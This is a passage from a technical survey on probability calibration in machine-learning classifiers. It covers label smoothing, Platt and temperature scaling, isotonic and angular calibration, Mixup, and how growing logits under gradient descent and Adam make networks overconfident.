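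smCE ≤ √(λ + optimization error) + 6·(Rademacher complexity) + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

The optimization error is the amount by which the penalized training loss exceeds its minimum. The Rademacher complexity measures how well the available predictors can fit random signs. It is the expected maximum of (1/n)Σ sᵢf(xᵢ) over the available predictors f, where each sign sᵢ = ±1 is chosen by a coin toss.

The first term bounds smCE on the training set. The bound assumes closure, meaning that if f is an available predictor, so is f + h(f) for every 1-Lipschitz correction h. It also assumes that no available predictor has a norm above 1. If f minimizes the penalized loss, no correction can lower that loss. The corrected predictor's penalty is at most λ, so a correction can reduce the squared loss by at most λ. The largest such reduction is the post-processing gap, which is at least smCE², so the training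 smCE is at most √λ.

Closure is a strong condition. Fujisawa and Futami show that it holds for the Laplace kernel, which measures similarity by e^(−|x − x′|), when there is one input feature. It fails for the Laplace kernel with several features and for the Gaussian kernel with any number. For those cases, they state a weaker bound of √(λ + terms of order 1/√(λn)), up to a further term that does not depend on λ.

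The limit on the norm is also a problem because a correction can double the slope of f, and we can apply such corrections repeatedly. A kernel class closed under such corrections therefore contains predictors with arbitrarily large norms. We can repair the argument by replacing λ with λ times the squared norm of the corrected predictor, but this product is not necessarily small.

For example, let x be uniform between 0 and 1, with η(x) = 1/2 + (1/2)sin(141x). With unlimited data and λ = 0.0001, ridge regression with the Laplace kernel predicts approximately 1/2 + (1/4)sin(141x). Its smCE is at least about 0.031, although √λ is 0.01. Fujisawa and Futami's versions of the bound for kernel ridge regression, which drop the limit on the norm but keep the λ term, therefore cannot hold for every distribution.

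Even where the original bound holds, it gives no useful guarantee for an unpenalized interpolator. With λ = 0 and a perfect fit, the first term is zero, but this only means that the training smCE is zero, as it is for any model that reproduces noisy labels exactly. If the class can output any pattern of zeros and ones on the training inputs, its Rademacher complexity is 1/2 and the second term is 3, while smCE can never exceed 1. In the kernel version, the fitted norm can be as large as 1/√λ, and the complexity term is proportional to 1/√(nλ), which grows without limit as λ goes to zero.

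In experiments on synthetic data with one feature, smCE was lowest at an intermediate λ for both kernel ridge regression and kernel logistic regression, consistent with the general trade-off. For logistic regression, smCE fell again when λ was extremely large, because the model then predicted the base rate for every input, which is calibrated but uninformative.

### Label smoothing and penalties on logits

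Label smoothing changes the training labels instead of penalizing the weights. With two classes, it replaces the target probabilities 1 and 0 with 1 − ε and ε. If m is the signed logit of a training example, its loss becomes

(1 − ε)·ln(1 + e^(−m)) + ε·ln(1 + e^m).

Ordinary log loss keeps falling as m grows, but this loss has a minimum at m = ln((1 − ε)/ε), where the predicted probability of the observed label is 1 − ε. For ε = 0.05, the minimum is at m = 2.94.

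Beck, Bar-Sinai and Levi (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Logit Regularization*, treat label smoothing as one of many penalties on logits. Their loss for each example is

(1 − α)·ln(1 + e^(−m)) + α·g(m),

where g is convex and symmetric around zero. Label smoothing is the case g(m) = ½ ln(2 + 2cosh m) with α = 2ε. Another choice is g(m) = m², which gives a best logit of about 1.11 for α = 0.1, or a probability of 0.75. Training no longer tries to make the margins as large as possible. It tries to gather all signed logits around the same finite value.

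This value comes from the penalty and not from the true probability. With unlimited data and a fully flexible model, label smoothing leads to the prediction

ε + (1 − 2ε)·η(x),

because η(x) of the examples at x have target 1 − ε and the rest have target ε. A model that interpolates instead fits the smoothed target of each individual example. The table compares the two cases for ε = 0.05.

| η(x) | Prediction with unlimited data | Fitted probability of the observed label when interpolating |
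|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| 0.6 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| 0.9 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.95 |

The first kind of model is underconfident at every η except one half. The second fits the same probability to a label that is almost certain and one that is equally likely to be either class. If its confidence on new inputs is also 0.95 but it is right only 75 per cent of the time, its calibration error is 0.20.

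Confidence on new inputs can also be much lower than on the training set. If the training inputs are linearly independent, every logit can reach its target exactly, and gradient descent started from zero finds the smallest-norm weight vector that does this, which points in the same direction as the squared-loss solution. In the previous section's example of signal shrinkage, a model trained with label smoothing at ε = 0.05 would therefore predict about 0.54 with the weaker signal and 0.65 with the stronger one, where the true probability is 0.9.

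Beck and colleagues also explain why accuracy is a poor guide to choosing the strength of the penalty. Suppose the signed logits are Gaussian. For a given mean, a larger spread raises the expected loss, so the best direction minimizes the spread relative to the mean. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this direction is Σ⁻¹μ, known as Fisher's linear discriminant, where μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the inputs multiplied by their labels. This direction does not depend on α or g, so the penalty affects only the length of the weights, which changes the probabilities but not the accuracy.

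For two Gaussian clouds without flipped labels, we can work out which target gives the right length. The true logit is 2μᵀΣ⁻¹x. If the loss is (m − a)² with target a, its minimizer is the weight vector

w = (a/(1 + D))·Σ⁻¹μ, where D = μᵀΣ⁻¹μ.

The probabilities are correct only if the target a = 2(1 + D). When D = 1, the lowest possible error rate is 16 per cent and a should be 4. When D = 4, the lowest possible error rate is 2.3 per cent and a should be 10. Choosing the right target therefore requires knowing how well the classes can be separated, which is much the same as knowing how confident the classifier should be.

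A classifier can be underconfident even when all its predicted labels are correct. Beck and colleagues prove that if one feature determines the label without noise and there are fewer features than samples, any such penalty puts all the weight on that feature. The classifier then labels every new point correctly, but label smoothing with ε = 0.05 still gives each label a probability of 0.95.

They also trained a linear classifier on features from an 18-layer residual network. Accuracy jumped when they added a small penalty, then changed little as they strengthened it. The result supports their explanation of the direction, but it does not identify a good value of α because they measured accuracy rather than calibration.

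For language models, *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) likewise describes smoothing as encouraging lower confidence on all samples. In *FedLAS*, Bahavan, Seneviratne and Halgamuge (2026) object that smoothing every example equally addresses only overconfidence, although the network may be underconfident on some training examples. Their method adjusts the smoothing for each example, using the length of the network's feature vector as a sign of the network's confidence. On several image benchmarks, it gave a lower expected calibration error (ECE) than recent alternatives while maintaining accuracy.

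## Recalibration after training

Early stopping and regularization limit the size of the logits during training. Recalibration leaves the trained model unchanged and passes each score through a simple function fitted to labeled data not used in training. It works regardless of why the scores are too large or too small, but it can't add information that the scores lack.

### Three ways to fit the correction

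Platt scaling, which John Platt devised for SVMs, replaces a score z with σ(Az + B), where A and B minimize log loss on a held-out set. This is logistic regression with the score as its only feature. Lin, Lin and Weng, in *A Note on Platt’s Probabilistic Outputs for Support Vector Machines*, prove that the minimization problem is convex, and strictly convex unless all the scores are equal. Their version of Newton's method solved it in six or seven steps on average. They also fixed a numerical error in Platt's published code, which computed 1 − p by subtraction. When the logit t = Az + B is 64, this subtraction gives exactly 0 in double precision, and the logarithm of 0 is infinite. The equivalent formula e^(−t)/(1 + e^(−t)) avoids the problem.

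Temperature scaling is even simpler and works with any number of classes. A network with k classes usually outputs k logits, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Temperature scaling divides all the logits by one number T before the softmax. A value above 1 makes the probabilities less extreme. The order of the classes doesn't change, so the accuracy stays the same. With two classes, this is Platt scaling with B = 0 and A = 1/T.

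The best temperature is easy to find if we search over β = 1/T, because log loss is convex in β. Most existing code searches over T, where the loss is not convex. With two classes, the slope of the loss with respect to β is the average of (σ(βz) − Y)·z over the held-out set. This slope rises with β, so we can find where it crosses zero by bisection. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) compared this method with four existing implementations and found that it was faster, with equal or lower test loss.

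Isotonic regression drops the sigmoid and assumes only that a higher score never means a lower probability. The algorithm sorts the held-out examples by score and starts with each example's label, 0 or 1, as its estimate. Whenever an estimate is lower than the one before it, the algorithm merges the two groups and gives every example in the merged group the group's average label. It repeats this until no estimate is lower than the one before it. For example, the labels 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, in order of score, become 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 0.67, 0.67, 0.67, 1.

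This flexibility helps when the label frequency doesn't follow a sigmoid. In the earlier example of signal shrinkage, the frequency of label 1 jumps from about 0.1 to about 0.9 as the score passes zero. Isotonic regression can reproduce this step, unlike a sigmoid. But isotonic regression often gives estimates of exactly 0 and 1 at the two ends of the score range, where a single new example with the opposite label makes the log loss infinite. Berta and colleagues prevented this by mixing in a small share of the uniform distribution. Even with this change, isotonic regression did considerably worse than temperature scaling on their boosted trees.

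### Why the training set won't do

Suppose a classifier separates its training data and we fit the slope β to the same data. Every logit has the right sign, so increasing β always lowers the loss, just as increasing the weights does during training, and the fitted slope is infinite. Recalibration then makes the probabilities more extreme, however noisy the labels are. Isotonic regression fails in the same way. When the examples are sorted by logit, all the zeros come before all the ones, so it has no labels to merge and the fitted function jumps from 0 to 1.

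A held-out set can cause the same problem if the classifier happens to make no mistakes on it. Platt's remedy was to smooth the targets. With N₊ held-out examples of label 1 and N₋ of label 0, he replaced the targets 1 and 0 with

(N₊ + 1)/(N₊ + 2) and 1/(N₋ + 2).

Platt scaling replaces the labels 1 and 0 with the targets (N₊ + 1)/(N₊ + 2) and 1/(N₋ + 2), where N₊ and N₋ are the numbers of positive and negative examples. The first target follows from Laplace's rule of succession. It is the probability that the next trial succeeds, given a uniform prior and N₊ successes in N₊ trials. Because both targets lie strictly between 0 and 1, each example's loss grows without limit as its logit goes to plus or minus infinity. Lin and colleagues use this to prove that an optimal solution always exists.

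For example, take 50 held-out examples of each label, all classified correctly with scores of 1 and −1. The smoothed targets are 51/52 and 1/52, so A = ln 51 ≈ 3.93 and the recalibrated confidence is 0.98, which is sensible after 100 correct predictions. But smoothed targets don't replace held-out data. If we fitted A to 500 training examples of each label that the classifier had interpolated, the confidence would be 0.998 even if a quarter of the labels were noise.

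For temperature scaling, Berta and colleagues let the temperature go to its limit and then mix the result with the uniform distribution, which gets a weight of 1/(N + 1) for N held-out examples. With two classes and 1,000 held-out examples, no predicted probability can exceed 0.9995.

### What no function of the score can repair

The decomposition in the first section splits the probability error into squared calibration error and the information lost by giving the same output to inputs with different η. Berta and colleagues state the corresponding result for any proper loss and any number of classes. Their refinement error is the lowest expected loss that any function of the model's output can reach, and their calibration error is the model's expected loss minus the refinement error. The refinement error is the sum of the expected loss of the true probabilities, which is unavoidable because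 of label noise, and the information lost.

No function of the output can lower the refinement error. A strictly increasing function, such as Platt scaling with positive A, leaves it unchanged because the function is invertible. Isotonic regression can raise it slightly by merging scores that have different true label frequencies.

In the earlier example with ‖w\*‖ = 2, ‖ŵ‖ = 4 and cos θ = 0.8, the probability error is about 0.069, of which 0.031 is squared calibration error and 0.038 is lost information. A temperature of about 3.1 shortens the weight vector to length 1.28, which removes nearly all of the calibration error but leaves the lost information unchanged. The classifier's probability for an individual input is therefore still typically off by about 0.2. Only a better weight direction, from more data or a better training method, could reduce that.

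### Angular calibration

The best function of the score is c, the label frequency among inputs that share it. For a linear classifier on Gaussian inputs, the norm-and-angle formula gives this frequency exactly, and Li and Sur turn it into a predictor:

f(x) = E_Z[σ(cos θ̂ · (ŵ·x)/‖ŵ‖_Σ + sin θ̂ · Z)].

Here θ̂ is an estimate of the angle between ŵ and w\*, ‖ŵ‖_Σ is the standard deviation of the fitted logit, and Z is a standard normal variable. Part of the true logit can't be determined from the score, so the predictor replaces that part with noise of the right size and averages over the noise. The noise vanishes when ŵ points in the same direction as w\*, and the prediction equals the base rate for every input when ŵ is orthogonal to w\*.

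Dividing by ‖ŵ‖_Σ makes the length of the fitted weights irrelevant, so the formula works for any direction, including that of the maximum-margin solution, if we know the angle.

It also requires the user to know the strength of the signal, which Platt scaling does not. Li and Sur treat the function σ as known and scale the true weights so that w\*·x has a standard deviation of 1, which makes the signal strength part of σ. For example, if the labels follow a logistic model whose true logit has a standard deviation of 3, σ(u) is 1/(1 + e^(−3u)), and the user must know the 3 or estimate it separately.

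The angle depends on the unknown w\*, but the training data contain enough information to estimate it when n and d grow in proportion. Li and Sur use a method by Pierre Bellec, which we can understand through the vector

u = vŵ + Σ⁻¹Xᵀψ/n.

X is the matrix of training inputs, and ψ is the vector of residuals (label minus fitted probability, for log loss). The number v measures how strongly the residuals respond to changes in the logits. In high dimensions, u behaves like an unknown multiple of w\* plus Gaussian noise. The squared length of the noise is about (d/n)r², where r² is the mean squared residual. Its inner product with ŵ is about γr², where γ is the distance by which fitting moves a training logit per unit of residual, the same quantity as λ in Park and Lee's correction. Subtracting both contributions gives

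⟨w\*, ŵ⟩² ≈ (⟨u, ŵ⟩ − γr²)² / (‖u‖² − (d/n)r²),

with all lengths and inner products weighted by Σ. The unknown multiple cancels, and dividing the square root by ‖ŵ‖_Σ gives the cosine, apart from its sign. Li and Sur print γ as the trace of a matrix, without dividing by nv. The division is necessary, since the trace grows with n while γ should not.

One can determine the sign by checking whether the score and the label are positively correlated on a small held-out set. The probability of choosing the wrong sign falls exponentially with the size of this set.

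Two theorems follow. First, the calibration error Δ_p tends to zero at every level p as n and d grow in proportion, and it is exactly zero for any n and d when the true angle is used. Second, the predictor converges to the function of the score that is best in squared error, excess log loss and every other Bregman divergence from η. Both theorems hold because f equals c when the true angle is used.

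### When Platt scaling reaches the same answer

Platt scaling can find this predictor without any estimate of the angle if the true link is a probit, σ(u) = Φ(au + b). Averaging a probit curve over Gaussian noise gives another probit curve, because

E_Z[Φ(m + sZ)] = Φ(m/√(1 + s²)).

The angular predictor therefore has the form σ(A·(ŵ·x) + B) with

A = cos θ / (‖ŵ‖_Σ·√(1 + a² sin²θ)) and B = (b/a)·(1/√(1 + a² sin²θ) − 1).

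Li and Sur prove that the fitted A and B converge to these values as the held-out set grows, with the training set fixed. If the link is a sigmoid, the recalibrated probability only approximates the true frequency, because averaging a sigmoid over noise doesn't give an exact sigmoid. The difference is small in practice. In the example with cos θ = 0.8, the best sigmoid stays within about 0.005 of the true frequency.

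Li and Sur tested the angular predictor and Platt scaling on logistic regression with a ridge penalty, using n = 1,000 samples and d = 2,000 correlated Gaussian features. The labels followed a sigmoid with slope 3 and intercept 1. The classifier's raw probabilities were badly calibrated. The estimate of ⟨w\*, ŵ⟩ was 0.436, close to the true value of 0.453, and the angular predictor was well calibrated on 20,000 test points. Platt scaling was well calibrated when fitted on 20,000 held-out labels, but not on 100. With 20,000 labels it fitted A = 0.340 and B = −0.152, compared with 0.299 and −0.160 from the probit approximation. A hundred held-out labels gave the correct sign of the angle in more than 99 per cent of 5,000 trials.

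The probabilities in this experiment were calibrated but far from η. The theoretical value of B implies an angle of about 60 degrees, so the score did not capture most of the variation in the true logit.

### Beyond Gaussian inputs

The theorems assume Gaussian inputs with a known covariance, which can be estimated from unlabelled data. The essential condition is that the true and fitted logits are jointly Gaussian. Both are sums over many features, so this should be nearly true if no feature dominates and none has heavy tails. Li and Sur sketch an argument for this without proving it. When they repeated the simulation with features built from coin tosses or uniform variables, the results hardly changed.

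The estimate of the angle was unstable on real inputs, so Li and Sur simulated the labels from known weights and gave their method the true angle. The next table shows their results averaged over 20 tabular data sets.

| Method | Held-out labels | Average ECE |
|---|---|---|
| No recalibration | none | 0.143 |
| Angular, with the true angle | none | 0.026 |
| Platt scaling | 100 | 0.049 |
| Platt scaling | 500 | 0.034 |
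| Isotonic regression | 100 | 0.058 |
| Isotonic regression | 500 | 0.038 |

The comparison favours the angular method by giving it the true angle, which no user knows. It still shows that the Gaussian formula is often accurate for real inputs, though not always. On a set of smartphone motion readings, the angular method had an ECE of 0.094, while isotonic regression with 500 labels reached 0.033. Since the angle and the link were correct, the inputs must have been too far from Gaussian or the covariance estimate too poor. Platt scaling with a few hundred held-out labels looks like the safer choice for most users.

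### Many classes and a single temperature

Chidambaram and Ge (2023) prove in *On the Limitations of Temperature Scaling for Distributions with Overlaps* that for some interpolating models, even the temperature chosen with full knowledge of η leaves a large error.

The basic construction has one feature and k classes arranged in pairs. Each class is uniform on an interval of length 1. Within a pair, the second interval starts a distance α after the first, so the two overlap over a length of 1 − α. The pairs are far apart. In an overlap, each of the two classes has probability 1/2, and the other k − 2 have probability 0.

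The model has to meet two conditions. First, at every training point, the logit of the observed class must exceed all others by more than ln k, and the other k − 1 logits must differ from one another by at most a constant. Second, the model must be regular, meaning that its logits barely change within a distance of k/(4N) of many of the N training points. This distance is about a quarter of the typical gap between neighbouring points of the same class. A model can meet both conditions because many training points in an overlap have no point of the other class that close. Chidambaram and Ge's definition of regularity restricts only the logit of the observed class, but their proof also requires the other logits to stay nearly constant. Otherwise, the second class's logit could rise sharply right beside the training point and make the prediction correct.

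Consider a new input close to a training point of class A, in the overlap of A and B.

1. The model strongly favours A. B is one of k − 1 losing classes with similar logits.
2. Raising the temperature takes probability from A and spreads it over all the losing classes. B's share can't rise much above 1/k at any temperature.
3. The true label is B half the time, and its log loss is then about ln k.
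4. The neighbourhoods where this happens cover a constant fraction of the overlap.

The excess log loss at the best temperature is therefore at least of order (1 − α − 1/k)·ln k. A uniform prediction over all k classes has an excess loss of the same order, so Chidambaram and Ge call the temperature-scaled model asymptotically no better than random.

With 1,000 classes in fully overlapping pairs and all losing logits equal, the best temperature gives the predicted class A a probability of 1/2 and each of the other 999 classes about 0.0005. The excess log loss is ½ ln 999 ≈ 3.5, compared with 6.2 for a uniform prediction. The model is calibrated for its top class, since A is right half the time, but the other half of the probability should all go to B, the class that overlaps with A.

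The model also hasn't lost any information in this example. Whenever it favours A, we know that the input belongs to the pair A and B, so moving the remaining probability to B would recover η exactly. By the decomposition, the whole excess loss is therefore calibration error. A single temperature can't remove this error. A method that corrects each class using only its own logit can't either, because B's logit is the same whether the model favours A or a class from another pair. The correction has to use A's logit to raise B's probability, for example by giving both classes of each pair the sum of their logits and then scaling up all the logits.

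### How Mixup avoids the problem

Mixup changes the training data instead of the outputs. It trains on weighted averages of two inputs, λxᵢ + (1 − λ)xⱼ, and averages their labels with the same weights. These averages provide targets between training points. Ordinary training provides none there, so the model's extreme predictions extend into that region. Where the classes overlap, a typical point lies between training points of both classes, and the average target there gives substantial probability to both.

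Chidambaram and Ge prove that models close to the optimum of a modified Mixup loss have an excess log loss below a constant, whatever the values of α and k. The modified loss mixes only points within a limited distance of each other. In d dimensions, it must also mix d + 1 points at a time, because the line segments between pairs fill no volume. This is impractical for large d, and they conjecture that ordinary Mixup is enough for neural networks.

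The experiments tested the theory with a 50-layer image network (ResNeXt-50). One task had two Gaussian classes in 300 dimensions with slightly different means. The others used image datasets in which each class was paired with another and a share of its training examples was relabelled as the partner class. Temperature scaling was applied after ordinary training but not after Mixup. The last column shows the loss of a uniform prediction, which is ln k for k classes.

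| Data | Relabelled | Ordinary training, log loss | Mixup, log loss | Uniform, log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussians, shift 0.25 per coordinate | – | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.69 |
| Gaussians, shift 0.01 per coordinate | – | 4.30 | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0% | 2.01 | 0.82 | 2.30 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50% | 5.95 | 1.77 | 2.30 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0% | 5.50 | 2.46 | 4.61 |
| CIFAR-100 | 50% | 8.02 | 3.54 | 4.61 |
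| SVHN (house numbers) | 0% | 0.69 | 0.34 | 2.30 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 50% | 4.18 | 1.50 | 2.30 |

Mixup did better throughout, and its loss rose much less as the classes overlapped more. On the house numbers, ordinary training had a lower error rate than Mixup but a higher log loss, so accuracy does not explain Mixup's advantage there.

But the results for ordinary training can't reflect the best temperature. As T goes to infinity, every prediction becomes uniform, so a well-chosen temperature should never do much worse than the uniform loss in the last column. With two Gaussian classes, the reported loss of 4.30 is six times that limit, even though 400 calibration points were plenty for fitting one number. The fitting procedure probably caused the high loss. Chidambaram and Ge followed a 2017 implementation by Guo and colleagues. Berta and colleagues compared it and three others with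 their own, and report that the step sizes in existing code sometimes led to poor solutions. The experiments are good evidence that Mixup restrains overconfidence, but they provide little evidence about the limits of temperature scaling.

### Reconciling the two results

Classes overlap in both theories, so overlap alone doesn't determine whether a single number can correct the probabilities. Li and Sur's setting has two classes and one score. Any probability that the correction takes from one class goes to the other, and the label frequency is close to a sigmoid function of the score, so Platt scaling has the right shape and only needs the right slope and intercept. Chidambaram and Ge's setting has many classes, and the correction has to move probability to one particular class that the model didn't predict. Their lower bound is vacuous with only two classes (k = 2). A large temperature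 then gives both classes a probability near 1/2, which is correct throughout an overlap.

The theories also differ in how close new inputs are to the training data. With few dimensions and many samples, a new input often lies next to a training point and gets a similarly extreme prediction. In the proportional regime with Gaussian inputs, new inputs are far from every training point, and their scores spread out smoothly around zero.

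Finally, the two papers set different standards. Li and Sur require calibration and the best function of the score, but accept that the score has lost information. Chidambaram and Ge measure the distance to η itself, and the lost information also increases that distance.

### Refine, then calibrate

If a temperature can repair calibration after training, we can ignore calibration when deciding how long to train. Berta and colleagues point out that the usual practice is still to stop at the epoch with the lowest validation log loss, which is the sum of calibration error and refinement error. These two errors rarely reach their minimums together. In a typical deep network, calibration error starts to rise once the network separates the training set and its logits grow. Refinement error may keep falling, because the network is still getting better at telling the classes apart. The epoch with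 the lowest log loss then comes after calibration error has reached its minimum but before refinement error has.

A simple model shows that nothing ties the two together. Suppose the inputs of the two classes are Gaussian with means μ and −μ and the same covariance Σ, so that w\* = 2Σ⁻¹μ. For a linear classifier with weights w, define

a = ⟨w, w\*⟩_Σ / ‖w‖_Σ.

The error rate is Φ(−a/2), and the refinement error also depends on w only through a. Both fall as a grows, and neither changes when we rescale w. The classifier is calibrated exactly when ‖w‖_Σ = a. Training can increase a while making ‖w‖_Σ much larger than a. Temperature scaling, which divides the logits by ‖w‖_Σ/a, then reduces the calibration error to zero, because in this model the label frequency is an exact sigmoid function of the score.

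The proposed procedure is to refine during training and calibrate afterwards:

1. After each epoch, fit a temperature on the validation set and record the validation log loss at that temperature.
2. Keep the epoch where this loss is lowest.
3. Apply its temperature to the final model.

The loss after temperature scaling estimates the refinement error. Step 1 fits the temperature and measures the loss on the same validation labels. Five-fold cross-validation, which avoids this overlap, gave no better results in tests on tabular data.

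Berta and colleagues trained two image networks ten times on each of three data sets. The table gives the average test log loss. Both columns include temperature scaling of the final model, so the difference comes only from the choice of epoch.

| Network and data | Stop on log loss | Stop on log loss after scaling |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.161 | 0.154 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 1.015 | 0.983 |
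| ResNet-18, SVHN | 0.120 | 0.119 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.123 | 0.120 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | 0.798 | 0.771 |
| WideResNet, SVHN | 0.109 | 0.109 |

The gains range from nothing to about 4 per cent. Accuracy rose by about half a percentage point on CIFAR-10 and hardly changed elsewhere. Further tests covered boosted trees and two kinds of neural network on 196 tabular data sets. The advantage was clear only from about 10,000 samples, which gave a validation set of 1,600. Results on smaller sets were very noisy. The new criterion usually led to a later stopping epoch than plain log loss. Stopping at the best validation accuracy also meant stopping later, but it often gave a poor log loss even after temperature scaling.

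The best epoch is sometimes earlier than the one the usual criterion selects. Berta and colleagues calculated calibration and refinement error for ridge-penalized logistic regression in the proportional regime as the penalty weakens, which stands in for longer training. Calibration error reaches its minimum first when most features are about equally informative, as in the image experiments. When a few good features are mixed with many poor ones, refinement error reaches its minimum first, so training stops too late under the usual criterion. Choosing the penalty by refinement error lowered the log loss by 2 per cent in one typical case and by up to 25 per cent where the two minima were far apart.

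Interpolation can still do harm under this procedure. In the simulation by Wu and colleagues, the excess error rose again as gradient descent approached interpolation, so the direction of the weights was getting worse, and no temperature can correct the direction. The criterion also depends on how well a single temperature corrects the model's calibration. When one temperature is not enough, as with the paired classes, the loss after scaling still contains calibration error, and the chosen epoch is again a compromise.

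## What happens in deep networks

Most of the theorems so far concern linear classifiers. In a deep network, the logit depends on products of weights from different layers, but the main step of the linear argument still holds. Once a network classifies every training example correctly, scaling up its logits always lowers the training loss. How large the logits grow in practice depends on the optimizer, the amount of data and the length of training.

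### Margin maximization in homogeneous networks

A network is homogeneous of order L if multiplying all its weights by a positive number c multiplies its logits by c^L. A network with L layers has this property if it uses ReLU activations, which replace negative values with zero, and has no bias terms (constants added in each layer). For example, doubling all the weights of such a network with three layers makes its logits eight times as large. With more than two classes, the signed logit of an example is the logit of its correct class minus the largest other logit.

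The normalized margin is the smallest signed logit in the training set divided by ‖θ‖^L, where θ is the vector of all weights. Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, study training on log loss from the moment when the loss is low enough to guarantee a perfect fit. They prove the following:

- A smoothed version of the normalized margin never decreases, and its difference from the exact one goes to zero.
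- Any direction that the weights approach is a stationary point of the margin-maximization problem, meaning that it satisfies the first-order (KKT) conditions for a maximum.
- The length ‖θ‖ grows like (ln t)^(1/L), where t is the training time.

The weights of a deeper network grow more slowly, but the logits scale with the length of the weights raised to the power L, so they grow like ln t at any depth, as in the linear case.

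In deep networks, too, the calibration error (CE) tends to the test error rate if the direction of the weights converges and the limiting network has no ties between its top two classes. The logits at a new input equal ‖θ‖^L times the logits of the same network with its weights scaled to length one, so under these conditions every confidence goes to 1 as ‖θ‖ grows. The limit of CE then follows from the earlier inequality between CE, test error and average confidence, which holds for any classifier.

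The margin result is weaker than in the linear case. The problem is no longer convex, so a stationary point need not have the largest margin. The proof for ReLU networks covers only gradient flow, and the proof for gradient descent with finite steps needs smooth activations. Many practical networks also have bias terms and skip connections, which generally break homogeneity.

The theorem also describes a limit that ordinary training approaches slowly. Lyu and Li trained convolutional networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and the normalized margin was still rising slowly after 10,000 epochs. When they increased the step size as the loss fell, the training loss dropped below 10^(−800) within 9,000 epochs. A loss that small requires signed logits above 1,800.

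### Adam and Muon

Many large networks are trained with Adam or the newer Muon instead of plain gradient descent. Adam divides each weight's averaged gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's typical size. For each weight matrix, Muon sets all nonzero singular values of the averaged gradient to 1, so the update is equally large in every direction.

Gronich and Vardi (2026) prove in *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* that both optimizers also approach stationary points of a margin problem, but with different measures of weight size. For Adam, the measure is the largest absolute weight, and for Muon it is the largest singular value of any weight matrix. The proof assumes that the activations are smooth, that the direction of the weights converges, and that the learning rate falls faster than t^(1/L − 1), or t^(−2/3) for three layers. In experiments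 on 2,048 MNIST digits, each optimizer reached the largest margin by its own measure, even with ReLU, which is not smooth.

Gronich and Vardi's later paper, *Watch Your Step* (2026), shows that the result for Adam depends on the learning rate. They consider rates that are constant or fall slowly, which are more common in practice. They prove that Adam with a constant rate does not maximize any fixed margin of the usual kind on deep linear networks with more than two layers. Different starting weights can lead to different limiting directions on the same data.

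The result about speed matters more for calibration. Under gradient descent, the signed logits grow by only about 2.3 whenever the number of steps increases tenfold. With a constant learning rate and more than one layer, Adam's smallest signed logit eventually grows linearly, by about ½ ln(1/β₂) per step, where β₂ sets how quickly Adam discounts past gradients. At the usual β₂ of 0.999, this is 0.0005 per step, or 50 per 100,000 steps. AdaBoost's scores grew linearly for a similar reason. Both methods rescale their steps, which largely cancels the shrinking of the gradients.

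This rate applies to training on the full data set, without the small constant that Adam adds to the denominator to avoid division by zero. With the common default of 10^(−8), the constant dominates the denominator only once the gradients are about that small, and the training probabilities are already extreme by then.

### Does size cause overconfidence?

In 2005, Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana found that neural networks were well calibrated. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues found in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) that the much larger networks of their time no longer were. The next table shows some of their results. The fifth column gives the expected calibration error (ECE) divided by the test error, a ratio that approaches 1 as the confidences approach 1.

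| Network | Data | Test error | ECE | ECE / test error | ECE after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, 5 layers | CIFAR-100 | 44.9% | 4.9% | 0.11 | 2.0% |
| ResNet, 110 layers | CIFAR-100 | 27.8% | 16.5% | 0.59 | 1.3% |
| LeNet, 5 layers | CIFAR-10 | 15.6% | 3.0% | 0.19 | 0.9% |
| ResNet, 110 layers | CIFAR-10 | 6.2% | 4.6% | 0.74 | 0.8% |
| ResNet, 152 layers | ImageNet | 22.3% | 5.5% | 0.25 | 1.9% |

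On CIFAR-100, the ResNet was right 72 per cent of the time. Its average confidence was at most 88.7 per cent, because average confidence and accuracy never differ by more than the ECE. The two ResNets trained on 45,000 small images were more than halfway to the limit, while the one trained on ImageNet's 1.3 million images was only a quarter of the way there.

Guo and colleagues also followed a 110-layer network through training on CIFAR-100. When they lowered the learning rate at epoch 250, its test log loss and test error both dropped. The log loss then rose for the rest of training, while the error fell from 29 to 27 per cent. The best temperature rose throughout training, which is direct evidence that the logits were becoming too large. A single temperature removed most of the ECE, so the main problem was the overall size of the logits.

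"On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks" (Guo et al., 2017) found that expected calibration error (ECE) rose when a ResNet was made deeper or wider, even though its classification error fell. The paper suggests that a larger network can lower its training loss further after fitting the labels, and so becomes more confident, but it does not claim to show causation. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, also affected calibration, and increasing it kept improving calibration well beyond the point where accuracy was best. Batch normalization, which rescales the values inside a network during training, made calibration worse in a six-layer network.

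The trend had changed by 2021, when *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues) compared 180 image models from 16 families. Some of the most accurate models were also among the best calibrated, notably Vision Transformers and MLP-Mixers, neither of which uses convolutions. CLIP, which was trained on images paired with text and not on ImageNet labels, was well calibrated for its accuracy.

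Size still had a small effect within most families. After temperature scaling, larger models had a somewhat higher ECE and a lower error rate. But Vision Transformers were better calibrated than BiT, a family of ResNets, at any given accuracy, and changing the size of a BiT model could not eliminate the difference. On images unlike the training data, larger models were better calibrated.

These results show that size alone does not explain overconfidence. A large network can fit noisy labels, but the data and the training also affect whether it does and how large its logits then become. In the random-features model in the section on regularization, for example, widening the network beyond the separability threshold reduced overconfidence.

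Minderer and colleagues could not attribute the differences between families to pretraining either. Increasing the pretraining set of one BiT model from 1.3 million to 300 million images left its ECE after temperature scaling at 0.0185. Longer pretraining made BiT models more accurate but worse calibrated. The researchers suspected that architecture plays an important part, but the families were also trained differently, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of architecture.

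### One pass or a hundred

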